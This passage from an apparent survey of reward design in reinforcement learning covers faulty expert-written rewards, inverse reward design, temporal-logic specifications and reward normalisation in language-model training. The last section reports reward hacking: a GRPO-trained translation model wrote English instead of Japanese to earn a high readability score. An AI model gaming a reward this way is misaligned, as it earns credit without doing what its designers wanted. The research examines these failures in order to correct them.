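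One participant's reward gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. This worked when the food was close to the water, but in the hardest layouts the best policy was to stay hungry and keep drinking. In this participant's version of the grid, food could be nine steps from water, and the agent had only about a 39% chance of going that far without becoming thirsty. If it stayed at the water, it could collect 0.5 on every step at no risk. As with the lava, a greater distance changed the best policy while the reward stayed the same.

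Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was by itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues consider this the main reason for the faulty rewards. "Hungry but not thirsty" may well deserve a higher reward than "hungry and thirsty", but if that reward is positive, an agent can collect it forever without eating.

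In the same study, 15 of 22 participants "overfit" their rewards, meaning that they had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. All 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. In one case, the abandoned reward scored about 138,000 over all of training and the final one about 1,000. But this comparison leaves out the algorithms and settings that the participants submitted. It shows that they often abandoned rewards that would have worked better with a standard algorithm, but not that the new rewards suited their own learners better. The study also covers only one small gridworld.

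In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 rewarded ways of driving, such as staying in lane, as well as outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes may help a car learn, but it also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

For nine of the publications, Knox and colleagues could estimate the return of a drive that ends in a crash halfway and compare it with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. The researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured staying parked. For example, suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and crashing halfway is worth −90. Nine successful trips make up for one crash, so driving is worthwhile if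 the car crashes less than once every 95 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving at crash rates up to about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

One of these rewards was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. The calculations also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. A researcher might defend a low crash penalty because a high one could teach a beginner not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start training with a low penalty and raise it as the car improves, until the reward matches what the designer wants.

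All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Trial and error would probably expose a reward that led to terrible driving in the researchers' own tests, but not one that did so only on other roads or after longer training. A designer can compare the rewards for a crash and a parked car before training anything, because the comparison requires no learning algorithm. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) develops a more systematic check, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. The result still depends on which behaviours the person compares. In the lava example, a person would find the error in a penalty of 2 by comparing the lava route with the detour, but not by comparing the lava route with the near charger.

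### Rewards as messages

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) and a 2019 paper, Ho, Littman and colleagues argue that people use reward to tell the learner something, rather than as a quantity for it to maximise. A trainer who gives a robot +1 for stepping towards a door may mean "yes, that way", but a robot that maximises total reward has a reason to collect the +1 again and again.

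MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback tends to depend on the learner's whole policy, which creates another problem for reuse. Suppose a trainer compares each action with what the learner usually does. If the right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0 and the learner chooses each half the time, the trainer gives +0.5 for the right action. Once the learner always chooses correctly, the right action is no better than usual and the trainer gives 0. The trainer has applied the same standard, but no Markov reward gives both 0.5 and 0 for the same action in the same state. Feedback recorded while teaching a beginner may therefore mislead a more advanced learner.

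One response is to build learners that interpret feedback the way people mean it. Another is to change how people give feedback. Methods that infer a reward from people's preferences have to assume a model of how people form those preferences, and a poor model can produce a poor reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran human studies to test whether they could influence people to express preferences that fit the assumed model more closely.

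### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. They assume that the designer chose the reward because it led to good behaviour in the training environments she had in mind. To infer what she wants, the robot therefore has to know those environments as well as the reward.

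Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights in the written reward, $w^*$ the weights in the true one and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. The features $\phi(\xi)$ describe a trajectory $\xi$, for example by counting its lava tiles. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde{w}$ is then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}\big]\Big).$$

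The expectation is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The higher this value, the more likely the designer is to write that reward. The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each possible true reward from the written one.

In the lava example, suppose the robot initially considers true penalties of 0, 2, 5 and 50 equally likely. The designer wrote 2 after testing the robot only on the map with the near charger. All four penalties lead to the same behaviour there, so her choice of 2 is no evidence for one over another. On the second map, the robot can choose the route with the best worst case. The lava route has a return of about −31 if the true penalty is 50, while the detour has a return of 0.7 under all four. The robot therefore goes around the lava, although the lava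 route has the higher return under the written reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulation called Lavaland. The training map contained dirt and grass, and the test map also contained 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify lava, but the written reward contained no reliable information about it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings during training but conflicting readings on unfamiliar tiles in the test. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

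The researchers also tested robots that had no direct indicator of terrain type, only 50 numbers describing each tile. The method still helped when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each tile as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Planning for the worst case brings back a version of the common-currency problem, because the robot has to compare returns under different reward functions. Adding a constant to one function can change which function gives the lowest return, even if it doesn't change which action scores highest under that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to choose a common reference point. Of the three they tried, the average behaviour in training worked best, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

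They also acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar cases. The method needs a lot of planning and a set of possible rewards that includes a reasonable approximation to the true one. It also assumes a simple pattern of errors, and the researchers didn't test that assumption on people.

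Booth and colleagues' study gives the approach mixed support. Many of their experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others, which is a good reason not to take a written reward literally. But five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layouts. The experts also tended to judge states one at a time, which is a systematic error, and Booth and colleagues suggest that future methods should account for such errors when inferring what a designer meant.

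Later work tries to get better evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compares people who write one reward for several environments with people who write a separate reward for each. An extension of inverse reward design combines the separate rewards into an estimate of the true one, so the designer doesn't have to find a single reward that works in all the environments. Abel and colleagues' combined linear program finds such a reward when the acceptable policies are already known.

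*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses which environments a designer should examine next, so that she can find and correct a reward's failures before deployment. In tests with simulated designers and six different initial environments, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they seemed. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but caused the self-driving car to crash.

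## Do logical specifications avoid these problems?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose replacing the numbers in a reward function with a yes-or-no judgement. A specification $\varphi$ has a set of acceptable trajectories, all of some fixed length. Used as a reward, it gives 1 to any trajectory $\xi$ in that set and 0 to any other, so an agent's expected return is the probability that it does the task acceptably. Because the judgement covers the whole trajectory, it can depend on anything that happened along the way.

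Specifications combine by the ordinary rules of logic:

$$(A \text{ and } B)(\xi) = \min\big(\varphi_A(\xi), \varphi_B(\xi)\big)$$
$$(A \text{ or } B)(\xi) = \max\big(\varphi_A(\xi), \varphi_B(\xi)\big)$$
$$(\text{not } A)(\xi) = 1 - \varphi_A(\xi)$$

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is $\max(1-\varphi_A(\xi), \varphi_B(\xi))$. A robot that recharges without touching lava but breaks the drying rule gets 1 for the first requirement and 0 for the second, so the minimum is 0.

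With logical specifications, a tenfold rescaling like the one that sent the bunny into the wolf doesn't change the combined task. Writing 10 instead of 1 for success still describes the same set of trajectories, and the combined task depends only on those sets. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* adds that almost any two values could replace 0 and 1 without changing what its method infers about a task.

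The Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues also uses minimum and maximum, but only on the goal states where tasks end. Specifications apply them to whole trajectories, but without the algebra's guarantee that an agent can combine what it has already learned. A robot that can do two tasks separately may therefore have to plan again to do both.

### The gridworld task as a formula

Even a short task on a small grid has far too many acceptable trajectories to list, so the designer describes the set with a formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use three operators that look back over the trajectory so far:

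- "Historically $a$", written $H\,a$: $a$ has held at every step.
- "Once $a$", written $P\,a$: $a$ has held at one step or more.
- "$a$ since $b$", written $a\;S\;b$: $b$ has held at some step, and $a$ has held at every step after the last time it did.

The complete task from the gridworld with lava and water is then

$$H(\lnot\text{red}) \;\land\; P(\text{yellow}) \;\land\; H\big((\text{yellow} \land P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\lnot\text{blue}\; S\; \text{brown})\big),$$

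where $\lnot$ means "not", $\land$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "if … then". The robot must never touch a red lava tile and must reach a yellow charger. Whenever it is on a charger after having been in blue water, it must have crossed a brown drying tile and stayed out of the water since.

| Tiles in order | Why it passes or fails | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, plain, yellow | Never entered water | 1 |
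| Blue, brown, yellow | Dried off before charging | 1 |
| Blue, plain, yellow | Never dried off | 0 |
| Brown, blue, yellow | Got wet after the drying tile | 0 |
| Blue, yellow, brown | Dried off only after charging | 0 |

The tiles in the first four rows are in the same order as in the junction trips that no Markov reward on positions could rank correctly. The last row satisfies the looser wording on the 2019 poster, which only required the robot to dry off "eventually".

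The formula refers to colours instead of positions, so it still applies when the map changes. If a charger disappears, a route through lava to another charger remains unacceptable. A list of acceptable tile coordinates wouldn't have this advantage. In his thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that this stability depends on a common vocabulary for describing what happens.

### Inferring a rule from demonstrations

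In the 2018 experiment, a robot already had the instruction to recharge and avoid lava but didn't know the drying rule. A person gave it five demonstrations. To score a candidate rule, the method compares the share $p$ of demonstrations that satisfy it with the probability $q$ that a robot choosing actions at random would do so. With $n$ demonstrations, the probability of the candidate is roughly proportional to

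$$\exp\Big(n\Big[p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big]\Big)$$

if $p$ is at least as large as $q$. Otherwise it is zero, because the method assumes that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance.

If all five demonstrations satisfy a rule, the expression simplifies to $1/q^5$. A rule that random actions satisfy half the time scores 32, while a rule that they satisfy one time in 100 scores 10 billion, because random actions are very unlikely to satisfy the stricter rule five times in a row. If one of the five demonstrations broke the stricter rule, that rule would still score about 8 million, so the method can tolerate a mistake.

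The method therefore favours the strictest rule that fits. With no limit on the candidates, it could select "follow one of exactly these five trajectories". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoided this by generating candidates from a small grammar of tile colours and operators. The grammar produced 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "the robot must be wet before it enters lava".

Favouring strict rules also saves time. If one rule implies another, random actions can't satisfy the stricter rule more often than the looser one. When both rules fit equally many demonstrations, the method can skip the looser rule. It computed $q$ for only 172 candidates, took about 95 seconds and recovered the drying rule exactly.

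Computing $q$ requires a sum over every possible trajectory. These trajectories form a tree that branches at each action and each chance event and ends in a 1 or a 0. A binary decision diagram compresses this tree by merging branches that have identical continuations and removing choices that make no difference. Once the robot has touched lava, for example, nothing it does later can make the trajectory acceptable, so a single 0 replaces everything below that point. With this compression, each calculation of $q$ took 0.4 seconds on average.

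The experiment shows that a robot can discover that wetness matters without anyone adding it to the state. But the conditions were favourable, because the robot could identify all four tile colours, the grammar included the operator "since", and the correct rule was among the candidates.

### Slips and larger searches

The 2018 model works poorly when moves can fail, because it treats the demonstrator as if she could foresee every failure. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* corrects this by letting each predicted action depend only on what has already happened. In one test, wind blew a robot off course and it failed its only demonstration. The new model still gave the intended task more than three times the likelihood of the alternatives. The 2018 model ranked that task last, below the hypothesis that the robot was acting at random.

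The new method also handled the full gridworld task, with a limit of ten steps. It received six demonstrations, with no labels showing which had succeeded. In one of them, the robot kept slipping and ran out of time before it could dry off. The method still ranked the correct task first among eight candidates, scoring it about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up, which left out the lava rule. But the researchers had built all the candidates from parts of the correct answer, so the test shows that the scoring works and gives little evidence about the search.

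The same work proves that the decision diagram grows at most linearly with episode length if an automaton of fixed size can track the task. For the full gridworld task, the diagram had 577 nodes, whereas a direct product of the grid, the clock and the automaton would have needed 2,560 entries for each automaton state.

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* searches over automata without using a grammar. It starts with a guess at the task and looks for places where the demonstrator's behaviour would be surprising if the guess were right. Suppose the guess is "recharge and avoid lava", but the demonstrator leaves the water and goes out of her way to a drying tile. The method labels the direct route to the charger as a negative example, on the assumption that it is unacceptable, and searches for a small automaton that fits all the labels so far. It then repeats the process with the new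 automaton as its guess.

Given prior knowledge of lava and chargers, the method needed fewer than six rounds and one unfinished demonstration to find a probable automaton. It took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for trying automata in order of size. It also learned the whole task from scratch, including that lava means failure, from two complete demonstrations. But the learned automata differed from the correct one on some sequences that the map and time limit made indistinguishable. Demonstrations on a map can't distinguish two tasks that lead to nearly the same behaviour there, and demonstrations on a map without lava can't show that lava should be avoided. A reward tuned on the map with the near charger has the same weakness.

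### Which failure is worse?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues emphasise that the robot can satisfy both requirements on their map, so an agent that optimises the combined specification must perform both tasks. When success is uncertain, a combined specification leaves out something the designer may care about.

Suppose a robot with a low battery has to recharge without touching lava. A short route runs along the edge of the lava, and the robot may slip. A longer route is safer, but the battery may run out on the way.

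| | Both requirements met | Touches lava | Battery runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Long route | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| Stay put | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An agent that maximises the probability of meeting both requirements takes the short route, which has a 90% chance of success, compared with 88% for the long route. If lava destroys the robot and a flat battery only means somebody has to carry the robot to the charger, most designers would prefer the long route. The specification can't reflect this preference, because it gives 0 to both kinds of failure.

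A designer who cares about the difference can restore it in several ways. One is to assign weights. If the penalty is 1 for a flat battery and $\ell$ for touching lava, the expected penalty is $0.1\ell$ for the short route, $0.01\ell + 0.11$ for the long one and 1 for staying put. The long route is best if $\ell$ is between about 1.2 and 89, so she has to decide how many flat batteries are as bad as one destroyed robot, an exchange rate that specifications were supposed to make unnecessary.

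She can also give avoiding lava strict priority, but then the robot stays put, because avoiding even a 1% risk of lava takes priority over any chance of recharging. Or she can accept at most a 2% chance of lava and maximise the chance of success within that limit, which selects the long route among these three options. The limit is easier to state than a weight, but she still has to choose it, and it may be too strict or too lax on another map.

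Vazquez-Chanlatte describes the ordering in his thesis as having two levels. A fixed rule first sorts behaviours into good and bad, and the environment then determines how risky each one is. If the robot can slip, a good path near a ledge is worse than one far from it. This explains why the robot should stay away from the ledge, but not how to choose between two paths that risk different kinds of failure.

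A specification is even less informative when no policy can satisfy it. If lava surrounds the only charger, every policy scores 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer waiting for help to entering the lava. A reward function that penalizes entering lava would still rank waiting higher.

So a designer can combine separately written specifications without a common unit, as long as she treats every failure of the combined task as equally bad. The objection to adding rewards applies to tasks where she considers some failures worse than others, and replacing each reward with a yes or a no doesn't specify how those failures compare.

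### Running as fast as possible

Some goals have no natural dividing line between success and failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no reward can't encode "run as fast as possible", but reply that one can often replace such a goal with a Boolean task that has the same effect. For example, an agent rewarded only for winning a race will hurry if it could lose at any moment.

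Suppose the runner has a 2% chance of losing at every step before the finish. A 20-step run wins with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and a 30-step run wins about 55% of the time. The agent prefers the shorter run even though speed isn't part of the specification.

This works because the risk of losing acts like a discount factor of 0.98. The opponent, rather than the designer, therefore determines how much speed is worth. If the opponent drops out, the risk disappears and the agent can walk to the finish. That is fine if the designer only wanted a win, but not if she wanted a fast time. She could set a deadline of, say, 25 steps, but an agent certain of meeting it would have no reason to finish in 20.

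### Goals without a deadline

The specifications so far refer to trajectories of fixed length. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can also express goals without a time limit, such as "eventually recharge". In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every environment after a predictable amount of experience only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true.

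To see why, suppose a robot must choose between two corridors and can't turn back. In the first, a door to a charger opens with a small probability $p$ at each step. In the second, it never opens. Given unlimited time, the robot is certain to reach the charger in the first corridor, however small $p$ is, and can never reach it in the second. But it can't tell the corridors apart until it has seen the door open, which takes about $1/p$ steps on average. Since $p$ can be as small as we like, no fixed amount of training is enough for every case.

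A deadline removes the difficulty. If $p$ is 0.0001 and the robot has 20 steps, even the right corridor leads to a charger only about 0.2% of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The theorem therefore doesn't affect the fixed-length specifications of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. It also concerns agents that have to learn how their environment works, so a robot that already knows the transition probabilities can plan for "eventually recharge" without this problem.

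Littman and colleagues had already proposed a compromise in 2017, in the paper that discusses scuffed walls and dropped forks. Their language, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), gives each temporal operator a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Eventually recharge" then means "recharge before the operator expires". With a 1% chance of expiry per step, the right corridor leads to success only about 1% of the time when $p$ is 0.0001. An agent that misses such rare events is therefore still close to optimal and can learn a good approximation in finite time.

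The designer has to choose the chance of expiry, which affects more than learning time. Suppose a robot can reach a charger in 10 steps with a 10% risk of falling into lava, which would end its attempt, or in 25 steps with no risk.

| Chance of expiry per step | Success in 10 steps, with lava risk | Success in 25 steps, no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 98% |

The robot takes the risky route if the chance of expiry is 1% and the safe route if it is 0.1%. So GLTL avoids arbitrary reward numbers for lava and chargers, but the expiry rate still determines how much delay the robot accepts to reduce danger, much as the discount factor did in the example with the missing charger.

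### Partial credit

A reward that arrives only when the agent completes the whole task gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, address this with a small language and a program, SPECTRL, that turns its instructions into rewards. A designer might write:

*achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)*

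The agent has to reach $q$ and then $p$ while avoiding an obstacle $O$ and not running out of fuel. The language also has "or" for tasks the agent can do in more than one way. SPECTRL builds the memory that tracks which sub-tasks the agent has finished, and adds partial credit for finishing more of them and for getting closer to the next one.

The SPECTRL experiments used a simulated robot that moved around a plane for up to 40 steps. The tasks ranged from reaching one point to visiting five in order. SPECTRL's success rate came close to 100% in every run on five of the seven tasks, and in four runs out of five on the two longest. Two earlier methods did poorly on the longer sequences because their policies had no memory. At one point on the map, for example, the right move depended on whether the robot had already been to another point. Partial credit mattered most on these long sequences,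 because without it the learner had to complete one by luck before it received any useful signal.

To measure partial success, SPECTRL replaces true and false with numbers. "Avoid $O$" becomes the distance to the obstacle, "fuel > 0" becomes the amount of fuel left, and "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the score again depends on the choice of units. Suppose two flights reach their targets. One stays at least 0.4 from the obstacle and ends with 0.3 units of fuel, so its score is 0.3. The other passes within 0.2 of the obstacle and ends with 0.8 units of fuel, so its score is 0.2. If fuel is measured in units ten times as large, the scores become 0.03 and 0.08, and the ranking reverses.

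The change of units can't make a failed flight count as successful, because a positive score still means the flight satisfied the specification. But it affects which successful flights the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, it can also affect how much risk of failure the agent accepts, because the agent maximises the average score rather than the chance of success. Jothimurugan and colleagues' guarantee that their credit for unfinished tasks preserves the best policy applies only when moves are deterministic, although they found that the credit also worked well with random disturbances.

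### Formulas need reliable labels

Like a reward machine, a formula about lava is useful only if the robot can identify which tiles are lava, and a robot with a camera has to recognise them in images. Rules that must hold at every step are sensitive to detection errors. If a detector wrongly reports lava on 1% of ordinary tiles, about 18% of safe 20-step trajectories are judged to break the rule $H(\lnot\text{red})$. The robot can also satisfy the formula while standing in lava if the detector misses an unfamiliar kind.

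Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, trained a network to recognise basic facts, such as "the agent is at a red object", from a limited set of labelled trajectories. They then gave the agent a new task as a reward machine built from those facts, and the agent trained on rewards it calculated itself. They used the correct labels to measure its actual performance. The table shows its average score on four tasks, each with a maximum of 1, alongside the scores of two alternatives: a method that predicts rewards for whole tasks directly from the same data, and their own method without partial credit.

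| Task | Learned facts, combined | Direct reward prediction | Combined, no partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1.00 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Visit six objects: red before blue, blue before green | 0.94 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Visit red, blue and green objects, avoid triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.23 |
| Find a green box in a closed drawer and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The first three tasks took place in a grid that the agent saw as an image, and the last one used a simulated robot arm. Li and colleagues also had the arm pick up three boxes in sequence, although no trajectory in the training data involved more than one box. On the robot tasks, the agent trained on directly predicted rewards earned high predicted rewards but almost none of the correct reward. This is good evidence that learning small facts and combining them by fixed rules can work better than learning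 each whole task at once.

However, a program written by the researchers produced the labels, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people label the data inconsistently. Li and colleagues also warn that an agent can still exploit ambiguity in the basic facts. For example, a formula can specify what to do with a "lifted" box without specifying whether a box that the arm has wedged against a wall counts as lifted.

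Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train an agent without labelled images in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. The agent knows the formula and receives a reward of 1 when it satisfies the task, −1 when it has made success impossible, and 0 otherwise. If the task is to collect an egg and then a pickaxe while avoiding lava, a −1 is evidence that the latest image showed lava. Across many tasks, such evidence helps the agent learn what each symbol looks like. The agent performed about as well as one given the correct labels in a grid inspired by Minecraft and in a navigation task, and it could follow new formulas without retraining.

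This removes the need to label every image, but to give the rewards, somebody still has to recognise success and failure. That is easy in a simulation, because the program already stores the lava's location. For a household robot, it may be no easier than labelling the images.

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, build the automaton into the neural network as a layer that works with probabilities instead of definite states. If the network assigns a 70% probability to the presence of lava, the automaton can assign a 70% probability to its "failed" state, and training can adjust the recognition of lava and the behaviour together. Umili and colleagues report better results than standard networks for sequential data, including transformers, and than two earlier ways of combining automata with learning. The method helps an agent learn labels when it already has the right automaton,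 but a designer who left out a rule would still have to notice the omission.

### Who writes the formula?

Vazquez-Chanlatte concedes in his thesis that specifications are "by no means a panacea", that writing them is difficult even for experts, and that many systems have none. The drying rule is one short sentence in English, but its formula needs six operators in the right places. If "once" replaced "since", for example, the rule would accept a robot that crossed a drying tile before it got wet.

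One response is to let people write in English and have a language model translate. Li and colleagues show that the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 can turn descriptions of reward functions into reward machines without having seen examples. This makes formulas available to people who can't write them, but a translator can only work with what the person wrote. For example, a faithful translation of "eventually" in the poster's version of the drying rule would let the robot charge while wet, and a translation that forbade this would depend on a guess about what the writer meant.

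The designer therefore needs a way to check the result, but a formula she couldn't have written may also be hard for her to read. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis proposes that the machine also give demonstrations, choosing a few trajectories that help a person infer the specification. For the faulty drying rule, a useful example would show a robot crossing a drying tile, wading through water and driving straight to the charger. If the machine presented this as acceptable, the designer would know something was wrong, even if she couldn't find the mistake in the formula.

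## Do the two problems arise when language models are trained with rewards?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train it by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the text so far is the state and each new token is an action. Developers often use several rewards at once, so the common-currency problem applies directly. The Markov-state problem mostly doesn't arise while the model can read the whole text, but it does in long tasks where software shortens the text to fit the model's input limit.

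### From rewards to advantages

Rewards for language models come from several sources. A preference model is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would like. An automatic check compares a final number with the known solution or runs a program against tests. A rubric is a checklist for a particular prompt that another language model uses to grade the answer. Developers also combine these sources. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which automatic checks and rubrics together did better than either alone.

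A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt. It then converts the reward $r_j$ of each answer into an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely when the answer's advantage is positive and less likely when the advantage is negative. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, even an answer with a high reward therefore becomes more likely only if its reward is higher than those of the other answers to the same prompt.

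Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. But developers who use several rewards usually add them up before calculating the advantage, so multiplying only one of them by ten changes the result, as in the bunny example.

Suppose a model writes four answers. Each gets 1 for being correct and a separate score for style.

| Answer | Correct | Style out of 10 | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with style out of 1 | Rewards normalised separately |
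|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −1.20 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| B | 1 | 5 | −0.24 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 0.24 | −1.10 | −0.48 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 1.20 | −0.55 | 0.30 |

When style is scored out of 10, training makes both wrong answers more likely, although nobody decided that style matters more than correctness. Dividing the style score by ten reverses the effect on every answer, so training makes the wrong ones less likely.

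*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for very large groups. If the rewards vary independently, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the rewards' sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second.

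Their remedy, MO-GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward, then adds the advantages. In the example, both correlations become 0.71. The last column of the table shows the effect on the four answers, which is the same whether style is scored out of 10 or out of 1.

As with rescaled modules, the result no longer depends on the choice of units, but it does depend on which alternatives are available. Suppose the model also writes a fifth answer, which is wrong and scores 0 for style. This widens the spread of the style scores, so each point of style counts for less. Answer A now has an advantage of 0.58 and answer D has 0.47, which reverses their order. Separate normalisation still sets an exchange rate between style and correctness, but the rate depends on which answers the model writes.

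Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can also exaggerate trivial differences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group of three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The division gives both groups similar advantages, although the quality gap is ten times larger in the first.

### Translations into the wrong language

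Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese. One reward estimated accuracy, and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read and varied more. With ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example from the paper, the GRPO-trained model wrote simple English instead of Japanese. With MO-GRPO, the readability score was 0.69 and the accuracy score was 0.66. Another language model rated the MO-GRPO translations better than the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the translations.

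A similar failure occurred when the target language was Chinese. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO training. When the researchers added a large penalty to the reward for output in the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO.

Most of the failure therefore depended on a readability score that was high for text in the wrong language. The mismatch in variance made this flaw matter more, but a model trained on readability alone could have exploited it too. Many cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, require only one flawed reward function and don't involve the common-currency problem.

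Designers don't always want rewards to have equal influence, either. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference model that favours long answers with a reward for staying near a target length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. The researchers consider this the best outcome when two opposed rewards are both important, but they acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem when, for example, safety matters more than style. A designer would then have to add weights.

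### Why a smaller weight may not help

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that summing rewards before normalising them can also hide differences between answers. Suppose a model writes two answers and each can earn two rewards of 1. If the first answer earns nothing, summing first gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, also normalises each reward separately, so the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41 when the second answer earns both. It then normalises the totals across all the prompts in a training batch.

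GDPO does not restore all the lost distinctions. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, so every answer still gets an advantage of 0, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages.

In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. For example, they used each method to train a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the GDPO model answered 29.4% correctly and exceeded the limit 6.5% of the time. The GRPO model answered 23.1% correctly and exceeded the limit 10.8% of the time.

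Liu and colleagues also tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model prioritize correctness by reducing the weight on length. Cutting this weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. They attribute this to the model learning to keep answers short first, because that is much easier than getting them right.

Normalising each reward separately may add to the problem. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short. After normalisation, a correct answer scores about 2 higher than a wrong one on correctness, but a short answer scores about 4 higher than a long one on length. Even if the length reward has half the weight, being short counts for about as much as being right. Separate normalisation can't explain why ordinary GRPO behaved similarly, because ordinary GRPO ranks a correct long answer above a wrong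 short one whenever the length reward's weight is below 1.

Changing the length reward worked better than changing its weight. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The designer no longer has to find a weight that keeps brevity from making up for a wrong answer, but still has to decide how much brevity is worth among correct answers.

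### Conflicting results

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, treat variance as useful information. They argue that a reward that varies a lot within a group has a stronger learning signal, so they multiply each separate advantage $A_k$ by the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of its reward as well as by the designer's weight $w_k$:

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k A_k}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k - \text{mean}(r_k))}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}$$

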